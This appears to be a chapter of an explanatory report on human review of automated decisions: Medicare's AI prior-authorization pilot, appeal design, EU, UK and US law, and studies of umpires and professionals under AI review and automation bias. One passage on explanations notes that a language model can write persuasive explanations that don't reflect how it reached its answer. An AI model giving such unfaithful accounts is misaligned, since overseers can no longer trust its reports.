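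After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. The doctor can file a formal appeal only after providing the treatment without approval and having Medicare refuse to pay for it, according to the National Law Review. The doctor must also warn the patient beforehand that Medicare may not pay. Patients who can't risk the bill therefore can't get a formal appeal.

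Resubmission seems to change many outcomes. In Texas, about 62% of requests succeeded on first submission and 84% after review by a physician, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, so more than half of the requests that failed at first later succeeded.

The companies earn a share of the money their refusals save. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says that a company loses its payment for a refusal if a resubmission or appeal overturns it, and that inaccurate decisions lower all its payments. The digital-rights group EFF sued CMS and obtained about 1,000 pages of records, which Cohen (2026) describes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. According to EFF, the records show that a low quality score cuts payments by only 5–10%.

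That may be too little. In a hypothetical case, a company earns $100,000 from 1,000 correct refusals at $100 each. It then adds 300 wrong ones, and doctors get 60 of them overturned. Even with a 10% penalty on all its payments, the company now earns 1,240 × $90 = $111,600. The financial penalty alone would not make the wrong refusals unprofitable, though handling resubmissions would use up some of the extra money, and the agency can also withhold payments or expel a company.

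The threat of losing an appeal adds little if appeals are rare. In traditional Medicare's older prior-authorization programs, KFF found that people appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals, so appeals overturned fewer than 2% of refusals. Comparable figures for WISeR are not public. Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* reports that members of Congress have asked CMS for them.

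The first months went badly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes the agency's warning letters to four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters by late February, and doctors in Washington complained of blank or incomplete ones. The New Jersey and Arizona companies mostly blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems. EFF found that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days.

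The first measured results came in November. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study comparing the pilot states with the rest of the country. Patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected over the first six months, and nearly 20% fewer of the other treatments studied. The gap was largest in the first three months. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

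Some of the drop may come from doctors who stopped asking for approval. An appeals process can't correct those cases, because no request was refused.

WISeR was still running in early December 2026. A House committee voted in June to cut off the pilot's funding, but the Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal. The temporary law funding the government expires on December 11, which gives Congress another chance to stop the pilot.

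### What an appeal needs

People need notice of a decision before they can appeal it. The patients whose letters never came could not contest a refusal they had not received, so a designer should treat a missing letter as seriously as a wrong decision. The notice should say that software took part in the decision and explain how to appeal and by when.

The reasons for refusing coverage have to be specific enough for a doctor to answer. If the reason given is "We found no record of six weeks of physiotherapy" rather than just "Not medically necessary", she knows which document to send, or that the software missed a page she has already sent. If a model can't identify the fact or rule behind its ruling, a person should work out the reason before the insurer refuses coverage.

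The reviewer should not be the person who approved the refusal, and she needs the authority to reverse it without asking a manager. She also needs information the machine didn't have, so she should be able to phone the doctor or order an examination. To limit automation bias, she can form her own view before seeing the machine's ruling.

Reviewers' time is the easiest of these things to underestimate. Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 requests a year and people appeal 11.5% of them. At 45 minutes each, the appeals take 8,625 hours, the work of about five full-time reviewers. If clearer refusal letters double the number of appeals, the insurer needs ten reviewers. If it keeps five, it has to halve the time for each case or let a queue build up.

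The deadline for an appeal should depend on how quickly delay increases the harm. A week may be fine for a knee operation planned for the spring, but a patient whose nursing care ends on Friday needs an answer before then. The rules should also cover what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. Continuing the treatment until someone decides will cost the insurer some money, while stopping it puts the whole burden of the delay on the patient.

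Finally, the results of appeals have to reach the people who maintain the system. For each successful appeal, the reviewer can record whether the refusal resulted from a missing document, a misread fact, a badly written rule or a difference of medical opinion. If the software misread a rule, the insurer should search for every other refusal based on that rule. At 2024 rates, nearly eight refusals went unappealed for each one appealed, so correcting only the appealed case could leave most of the errors uncorrected.

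Retraining the model on appeal results alone would be a mistake because the data would come mostly from patients with the time, health and help to appeal. This is another form of the selective labels problem.

### What the law requires in December 2026

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health plans from letting AI refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified professional must make that decision, and the software must use the patient's own history, not only group data. The law generally doesn't cover Medicare Advantage or employers' self-funded plans, which fall mainly under federal law.

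Requiring a doctor to make the decision doesn't guarantee that the doctor will consider the case carefully. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's description of its process.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

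The word "solely" leaves a gap, since a company could add an employee who approves whatever the machine produces. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an insurer whose staff almost always follow a program's estimate could struggle to argue that its staff make the decisions. In a 2025 case about the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet, the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

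The EU's AI Act adds two rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used for credit and public benefits:

- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively and, as mentioned earlier, override its output.
- Article 86 lets someone whom a decision has seriously affected ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not provide an appeal.

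The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a separate chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it may be of little use before those dates.

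The clearest European right to appeal a machine's ruling covers social media. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms above a certain size have to give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, and let users complain for free for at least six months afterward. They can't decide complaints by automation alone, and qualified staff have to supervise the process. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

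The UK has made it easier for organisations to automate decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions that significantly affect people, if the organisation tells them about the decisions and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules took effect in February 2026. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as automated when it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not be enough to avoid the rules.

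### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Most of these laws rely on a person to correct the machine. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that this often makes matters worse. He compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and can't reliably tell the two apart.

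He also argues that an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it, even if that person seldom catches anything. The checker then takes the blame when something goes wrong, instead of those who built or bought the system. A rule meant to restrain the use of algorithms therefore ends up legitimising it.

One reply is that an appeal is a better check than routine oversight. A clerk approving hundreds of outputs has no reason to doubt any one of them, while in an appeal, a doctor points to a possible mistake and often supplies new evidence. Reviewers often reverse refusals, as the high success rates in Medicare Advantage show. But this only helps those who appeal, and Green's objection still applies to an insurer that defends all its refusals by citing an appeals process that people use for about one in nine of them.

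In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that people in automated systems have jobs besides catching errors, such as taking responsibility, treating those affected with dignity, and keeping things running when the machine fails. A claimant may reasonably want a person to hear her case even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But an agency that employs reviewers for this reason shouldn't also count them as a safeguard against error.

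Removing the person could also lead to worse decisions. When a software fault produced wrong scores in Allegheny County, child-welfare staff resisted many of them, but a fully automated system would have acted on them all.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned human oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to review and reject that case. The same requirement seems right for appeals. An insurer could mix some refusals it knows to be wrong into its reviewers' caseload and count how many they reverse. If the reviewers miss most of these, the right to appeal is not a good reason to trust the system.

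### When the machine gives no ruling

Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025. That July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal when Kartal hit a shot long and the system made no call. The umpire stopped play, made a phone call and ordered the players to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost the replayed point and the game, though she won the match.

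The club that runs Wimbledon later said operators had switched off tracking on part of the court by mistake. The system missed three calls during that game, and the umpire, who didn't know it was off, made the other two himself.

Wimbledon's fallback was for the umpire to make the call if the system failed, and for the players to replay the point if he couldn't. But he wasn't alerted that the tracking was off, so he had no reason to watch that part of the court more closely. Television replays showed the ball landing out, but he had no procedure for using them. In response, the club removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand, which prevents this mistake but not an outage caused by a power cut or a broken camera.

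A fallback needs an alarm, a person ready to take over, and evidence for that person to use. If a hospital's prescription checker stops working, for example, the doctors and pharmacists should know at once, because the lack of an alert normally suggests that an order is safe. The hospital should also decide in advance which orders a pharmacist will check by hand during a failure, and who will review the orders that went through before anyone noticed it.

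## How people decide when they know they can be overruled

People who know that a machine can overrule them may take more or less care, or lean towards the mistake that is less painful to have reversed. The best evidence comes from sport, where cameras recorded the correct call both before and after review began.

### How review changes the cost of a mistake

Suppose a tennis umpire minds an uncorrected mistake by 10 points on some scale of discomfort, and review reverses 40% of mistakes. If a reversal is mostly a relief and costs the umpire only 5 points, the average mistake now costs

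0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points,

and the umpire has less reason to concentrate. If a reversal in front of a crowd costs 15 points, the average rises to 12, and the umpire has more reason to concentrate.

The cost may also depend on the kind of mistake. Say that a reversed "in" call costs 5 points and a reversed "out" call costs 15. The umpire then does best to call a ball in whenever the chance that it was in is above

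8 / (8 + 12) = 40%,

instead of 50% without review. The umpire sees the ball no better or worse than before, but makes more mistaken "in" calls and fewer mistaken "out" calls. If nothing else changes, total mistakes go up.

Baseball umpires responded to such pressures long before a machine could overrule them. Green and Daniels found in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?* that umpires were as much as 19 percentage points less likely to call a strike at the corners of the zone when another strike would put the batter out. Maryland Today's *mlb umpires save energy for the hard calls* describes research in which umpires were much more accurate on high-stakes calls, which draw the most criticism. They also saved their concentration early in games for more important calls later.

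### The Hawk-Eye study

Almog and colleagues compared tennis umpires' calls with and without Hawk-Eye review, using men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008. The November 2026 version of the study covers 698 matches. In 109 of them, Hawk-Eye tracked the ball but players could not yet challenge calls.

Hawk-Eye's records give each bounce and the winner of each point, but not the umpire's call. The researchers therefore worked out the mistaken calls from what happened next:

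- If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the umpire must have called it in.
- If play continued for at least three more strokes after a ball landed out, the umpire had also called it in.
- If every stroke landed in but the player who hit the last one lost the point, the umpire had called that stroke out.
- If a first serve landed in but the server then hit a second serve, the umpire had called the first one out. The researchers used this clue only for serves within 40 mm of the line.

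A successful challenge would hide the original mistake, so they also matched the bounces to tournament records of challenges and restored the umpire's first call. When they checked this matching against video of 43 matches, it had linked 136 of 144 challenges to the right point.

The table gives the change in mistakes under review, after adjusting for things like the ball's speed, the score and the round of the tournament.

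| Where the ball landed | Mistake | Change (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Up to 20 mm out | Called in | +8.6 | −0.1 to 16.3 |
| Up to 20 mm in | Called out | −4.1 | −11.4 to 4.0 |
| 20 to 40 mm in | Called out | −7.7 | −13.6 to −1.3 |
| First row minus the average of the other two | | 14.5 | 1.7 to 25.9 |

Without review, umpires wrongly called "in" on about a quarter of the balls that landed up to 20 mm out, so a rise of 8.6 percentage points is large. But the intervals for the 8.6 and 4.1 figures both include zero, so neither is strong evidence alone. The last row is better evidence that umpires traded one kind of mistake for the other.

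The change also seems to have been gradual. The share of balls within 20 mm of the line that umpires called "in" had been falling slightly each month before review was introduced, and it rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month afterwards. A trial of only a few weeks might have missed most of the effect.

### Why a mistaken "out" call became worse

When Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was out, the remedy is simple, because the point should have ended there. A mistaken "out" call stops a rally that the players can't resume, so the umpire must either replay the point or award it to the player who challenged. Either choice can anger a player and the crowd. An umpire who is unsure can avoid this by calling the ball in.

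Umpires may have had other reasons to call more balls in. A leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to do so, and the men's tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess them at the time. But review corrected a larger share of mistaken "in" calls than of mistaken "out" calls, so umpires may have seen "in" as the call more likely to be corrected. They may also have learned from the reversals that they had been calling too many balls out. They called only 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line "in" before review, and 49.0% with it. Learning alone should have reduced mistakes on the closest balls, but on serves those mistakes increased.

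Umpires' calls after a reversal fit the idea that they were trying to avoid repeating the mistake. They were more likely to call later close balls in during the same match after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, and less likely to after it reversed an "in" call. The response to each additional reversed "out" call was 8.9 percentage points larger.

Any challenge might make an umpire more careful, so the researchers also compared the calls that followed a reversal with those that followed an upheld call. After a reversed "out" call, later calls shifted towards "in" by 11.5 points more than after an upheld "out" call. After a reversed "in" call, they shifted towards "out" by 6.7 points more than after an upheld "in" call. The difference between the two effects could easily be chance. Players choose which calls to challenge, so these comparisons can't prove that the reversals caused the shifts.

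### More mistakes on the closest serves

On serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, the mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from a baseline of about 32%. On other shots that close, it fell by 3.1 points, though that drop could be due to chance. Umpires made fewer mistakes on balls 20 to 100 mm from the line, for both serves and other shots.

Serves average 150 km/h, compared with 83 km/h for other shots, but the umpire knows when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land. The researchers suggested to Kellogg Insight that umpires were already watching serves as closely as they could. If so, extra effort would have helped with the rest of the rally but not with serves, where the main change was a greater tendency to call balls "in".

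The same might happen with a hospital's hardest diagnoses. If doctors are already doing their best on these, the prospect of review could change which mistakes they make without making them more accurate.

### Two figures that need correcting

Kellogg Insight reported that umpires' overall mistake rate dropped by 8% after Hawk-Eye review began. That is a drop of 1.1 percentage points on balls within 100 mm of the line, adjusted for differences between matches. With a standard error of 0.8 points, the drop is not statistically significant, and the result is consistent with anything from a fall of nearly 3 points to a small rise. It is still useful evidence against the fear that umpires would stop trying once a machine could correct them, but it doesn't establish that review made them more accurate.

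The February 2025 version of the study, *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, also estimated that umpires cared 37% more about mistaken "out" calls under review. The estimate depends on a model in which umpires weigh the effort of paying attention against the discomfort of being wrong, and the November 2026 version no longer includes that estimate. The shift in the calls themselves doesn't depend on the model.

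### The weakness of the before-and-after comparison

Hawk-Eye review was not randomly assigned to tournaments. Nearly all the matches without review were played before those with it, and 71% of the tournaments without it were in the top Masters tier, compared with 46% of those with it. The data also don't identify the umpires. If officiating changed around 2006 for some other reason, the apparent effect of review could be due to that change.

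To reduce this risk, Almog and colleagues looked only at the six events that appear in the data both with and without review. The difference shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer statistically significant, partly because there were fewer matches. It stayed positive when they left out any one of the six events. The comparison supports the main finding but leaves the size of the difference uncertain.

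Hawk-Eye is also almost always right, so an umpire can't plausibly blame the machine. A doctor overruled by a less reliable system could blame it, so she may feel less embarrassed and may have less reason to change her next decision.

### Baseball umpires in 2026

Lee and colleagues looked for similar changes in baseball, using 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026. For each season, they estimated the location at which umpires switched from mostly calling strikes to mostly calling balls, and how sharp that switch was. A change in the location suggests that umpires are applying a different standard, while a sharper switch suggests they are judging where pitches land more consistently.

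In 2026, the zone that umpires called shrank by more than the trend of the previous 11 seasons predicted, especially at the bottom and the outside edge. The sharpness of the switch stayed close to its trend. Umpires called far fewer strikes on pitches just outside the machine's zone, but generally made about as many mistakes on pitches just inside it. For the most common type of fastball, the results were:

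| Mistake near the edge of the machine's zone | 2015–2025 average | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pitch outside the zone, called a strike | 41.9% | 25.0% |
| Pitch inside the zone, called a ball | 15.3% | 15.4% |

But the league introduced the machine's zone and the challenges in the same season. Umpires before 2026 were not trying to call that zone, so many of the calls counted as mistakes in the table may have been correct by the standard of the time. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the difference in official definitions, but every umpire changed over at once, leaving no comparison group that kept the old zone or worked without challenges. UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* explains that the site grades 2026 calls against the new zone and earlier calls against the old one, so its public accuracy scores don't show whether umpires improved.

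Umpires would move towards the machine's zone whether they sincerely accepted the new definition or only wanted to avoid public reversals. The second motive appears in the title of *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, 2026), a paper that Almog and colleagues cite. It is also unclear when umpires began responding to the new system. According to the fan site FanSided, they were already calling fewer borderline strikes in 2025, possibly because they were preparing for it or because something else had changed.

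The analysis of individual reversals doesn't have this problem, because it compares calls within the same season. After the machine changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a slightly larger zone at the same edge for the rest of the game than they did after the machine upheld a call. After it changed a strike to a ball, they seemed to call a smaller one, though that could be chance. Neither effect was detectable at the start of an umpire's next game, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small one. This suggests that a few public corrections, spread over many games, may be a poor way to train people.

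Review may also have reduced favouritism. In earlier seasons, umpires generally called a smaller zone for batters with several All-Star selections than for batters with none. That gap narrowed in 2026. The new definition is a less likely explanation here, since it applied to all batters. But umpires still called the largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the smallest when he had two strikes and no balls, so they seem to remain reluctant to make a call that ends a batter's turn.

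### Writing for an AI judge

In these sports, nobody reviewed the calls in the same way before the machine was introduced, so the evidence can't separate the effect of being checked by AI from the effect of being checked at all. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested the difference in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. In November 2024, they paid 208 online workers in the US to write captions for 20 pictures. Half knew that ChatGPT would judge their captions and half that a graduate student would. Each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture earned a $1 bonus.

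Workers with the AI judge wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters compared with 229, but spent less time on each, 85 seconds compared with 94. For captions of the same length, quality was 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower, whether people or a language model graded them. These workers were also nearly twice as likely to paste text, a sign that they were using outside tools. The pasted captions tended to be better, so pasting doesn't explain the lower quality.

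The caption writers may have believed that a machine rewards length, or they may have felt less obliged to a machine than to a person. Either explanation would matter for a system that reviews written decisions. A case handler who knows that a language model will read her reasons might write more without thinking harder about the claim. But nobody could overrule the caption writers, and a professional with a reputation to protect may behave differently.

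### Being seen to agree with the machine

Dismissible alerts only work if people change their minds, which they may be reluctant to do in front of a manager. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork to sort images into categories. The freelancers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A human-resources specialist rated them, and the best-rated 30% would be offered a second job at double the pay.

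Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. Others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers switched to the AI's recommendation | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The workers who knew their switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They followed good advice less often and got no better at choosing when to switch, even though they knew the specialist had been told to look for accuracy in the same AI-assisted task. Telling another group that the specialist already knew about their strong work history did not help.

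The workers apparently worried most about seeming unsure of their own judgement. When they chose which quality their public feedback would emphasise, the share who picked confidence in their judgement more than doubled if the feedback would also reveal how much they had used the AI. The worry had some basis, because when returning workers rated one another, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, even though the raters' pay depended only on the other person's accuracy.

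In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog found that people took less AI advice when others could see whether they took it, even when those observers' opinions didn't affect their pay. The effect was stronger among minority participants than among white participants. A hospital that displays how often each doctor accepts alerts could therefore discourage doctors from accepting correct alerts, some more than others.

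### What a designer can change

Designers of a review system can choose who sees a reversal. Front Office Sports reported that at a baseball game in Cincinnati early in the 2026 season, the crowd roared as the automated ball-strike system overturned two third-strike calls in a row by the umpire C.B. Bucknor. Players challenged six more of his calls that day and won four. "Everybody sees it," said Alex Cora, the visiting team's manager. ESPN's *2026 MLB ABS challenge system tracker* (2026) also keeps a record after the game, ranking umpires alongside players and teams.

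A hospital can correct decisions more discreetly than tennis does, by telling only the doctor concerned. But embarrassment may help keep people careful. The tennis data can't be used to measure this effect, because television viewers could see umpires' mistakes even before review, and Hawk-Eye then changed the speed, publicity and consequences of correction all at once. A hospital could measure it by randomly assigning some departments to tell only the doctor about a reversal and others to tell the whole team, then comparing the doctors' initial decisions.

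A designer can also change how much work each remedy creates for the person who was overruled. Suppose an insurer makes its case handlers phone the customer and write a report whenever the machine reverses a refusal, while another team deals with reversed approvals. Handlers will soon learn to approve doubtful claims. To prevent this, the insurer can give those calls and reports to the other team too. If wrongful refusals do much more harm than wrongful payments, it might keep some of the difference, but it should measure how much this shifts handlers' decisions.

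Counting reversals in appraisals is riskier because staff can reduce their reversals while making more mistakes. A case handler might make 40 wrongful refusals and 40 wrongful approvals a year. If customers successfully challenge a quarter of the wrongful refusals and nobody challenges an approval, she has 10 reversals on her record. If she then starts approving more doubtful claims, she might make 20 wrongful refusals and 90 wrongful approvals. Her reversals would fall to five, but her mistakes would rise from 80 to 110.

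A fairer appraisal would use a random sample of her decisions, including approvals, and weight each mistake by the harm it does. If managers could see those results but not how often she changed her mind after an alert, she would have one less reason to reject good advice.

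## Keeping people independent, attentive and skilled

AI review systems still rely on people to make the initial decision, and many also rely on them to decide whether to accept an alert or uphold the AI's ruling on appeal. Working with the AI can make people worse at both jobs. They may defer to wrong output, stop checking output that is nearly always right, or get too little practice to decide well without the AI.

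### Wrong output misleads experts too

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists were given suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

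| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so part of the drop may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Studies that also test people without advice suggest that bad advice itself does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which participants were much less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than with none.

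People may be no more careful with advice from other people than with advice from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it had that label. Telling people that a suggestion comes from a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them from wrong advice.

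When people agree with a wrong machine, they may be making a mistake they would have made without it, rather than deferring to it. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93. But they had also diagnosed the same cases unaided, and in 81 of those 93 they had been wrong then too. Wrong output led them to abandon a correct diagnosis in only 12 cases, while 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right with the AI's help.

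Those 12 cases are still a large share of the ones in which an AI error could have overturned a correct diagnosis. The pathologists disagreed with the AI in another 27 of its 120 errors, so they were right unaided in at most 39 (12 + 27). When the AI was wrong, it therefore overturned at least 31% of the pathologists' correct diagnoses. A hospital that buys a more accurate system will see fewer such cases, even if its pathologists are just as easily misled.

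Deference also varies widely between settings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and no such bias in four others. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. The admissions officers in Lee and colleagues' study fit that pattern, since it made little difference to them which score they saw.

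The mammogram study doesn't fit it, because its radiologists were experts doing a familiar task. They may have deferred because they could check the suggestion only against their own reading of the same image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when output is harder to verify. The evidence on time pressure and experience is less consistent, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*.

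### When a recommendation gives people cover

People may also follow a machine's advice without believing it, because they would bear less of the blame if things went wrong. Albright found a way to separate this effect from the effect of the information the machine provides.

Judges in Kentucky already had a computed risk level for each defendant before June 2011. A new policy then recommended against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, but the state did not change how it calculated risk. If judges used the system only to predict who would miss court or be rearrested, the recommendation should not have changed their bail decisions.

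Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants, for whom there was no such recommendation. Some of that rise may have had another cause, because the policy also told judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump in judges' decisions at that line implied that they had used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% gave the 30–40% increase in marginal cases mentioned earlier.

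Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. The computer gave judges little information about them, yet the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

A recommendation can change a judge's decision by protecting her from blame, even if her estimate of the risk stays the same. Suppose she counts jailing a defendant as a harm of 2 points and being blamed for a released defendant's new crime as a harm of 10. She is better off releasing him if the risk of a new crime is below 2/10 = 20%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, that threshold rises to 2/5 = 40%. She would then release a defendant with an estimated risk of 30%, whom she would have jailed without the recommendation.

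Albright did not observe the judges' motives, and says in the current abstract only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions". Evidence from elections gives some support to the idea that recommendations provide judges with cover. Angelova and colleagues found that before an election, judges' release decisions moved towards recommendations to detain, then returned to normal soon after the vote.

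A review system gives case handlers a reason to go along with the machine. When a decision turns out badly, a case handler can say that it passed the check if the machine raised no alert, but if she dismissed an alert, the file shows that she ignored a warning. An agency can reduce this pressure by promising staff who disagree with the machine and record a sensible reason the same protection as staff who agree with it, but it has to keep that promise the first time such a case goes wrong.

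### Deciding before seeing the answer

One way to reduce deference is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 online participants who chose ingredients to replace in meals. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

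Recording a judgement first can also make people resist good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The knee radiologists described earlier also decided first, and they mostly kept their own answers when they were wrong and the AI was right.

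Whether that resistance is worth having depends on who is usually right when the two disagree. Suppose that people who see the machine's answer first end up with it in 80% of disagreements where the machine is right and 60% where it is wrong. For people who commit first, the figures are 60% and 40%. In 100 disagreements, the number of correct final decisions is then:

| Machine right in | Machine's answer first | Person commits first |
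|---|---:|---:|
| 60 of 100 | 64 | 60 |
| 40 of 100 | 56 | 60 |

When a machine is usually right, having people decide before they see its advice can lower accuracy. A review system needs their initial decision anyway, but its designer can recover some of the lost accuracy by making it easier for people to change their minds. For example, an alert asking a doctor how her plan deals with this morning's low potassium result gives her something new to consider, and she can answer without admitting a mistake. Asking "Are you sure?" invites her to defend her decision.

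A system can also withhold its answer when it is unsure. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), this limits the harm from wrong output but increases false negatives. That could be a bad trade-off for a hospital that worries most about missed illness. The hospital should at least make "the system could not assess this case" look different from "the system found no problem".

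### Explanations and checkable evidence

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Knowing why a system's recommendation differs from their own may help doctors judge whether the reason is a good one, but a language model can write a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

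People need AI output they can check faster than they could do the work themselves. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a tool designed to provide this. A default judgment is a ruling for the side that sued when the other side doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, debtors respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases. Court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request for judgment against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers examined 188 cases the court had decided for the debt collector and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

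The tool first finds the pages relevant to a requirement. A language model then picks out the quotes and tables it needs, and the software discards any that it can't find in the original file. After this check, the model recommends whether to mark the requirement as satisfied and links to the remaining quotes and tables.

Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases, half of them with the tool. Those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. On the five of seven requirements where the time saving was statistically significant, it ranged from 24% to 34%. These are the accuracy figures for five requirements:

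| Requirement | Student alone | Tool alone | Student with tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Judgment requested matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The tool helped most with finding a particular fact in about 55 pages, which is slow to do but quick to verify. Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students didn't make. Students with the tool usually did slightly better than the tool alone, but that difference could be due to chance.

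The experiment doesn't show that the citations were responsible, because every group that had the tool's recommendations also had the citations. The students were also new to the work, had ten minutes per case and followed an explicit checklist, so experienced court staff might gain more or less than they did.

The tool advises a court's attorneys before they decide. To turn it into a review system, the court could have them decide first and then show them only the requirements on which the tool disagrees, with the relevant passages. That would keep their judgement independent, but it would save much less time, since they would have to search the file themselves.

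### Why a better machine is harder to supervise

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Supervising an accurate machine is a similar task because the machine rarely makes errors. The fact-checkers described earlier spent much less time on statements when the machine was confident.

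The remaining errors can also be harder to spot. Face-recognition software gives two photos a similarity score and treats them as a match if the score is above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the software wrongly matches fewer strangers, but the strangers it does match look more alike.

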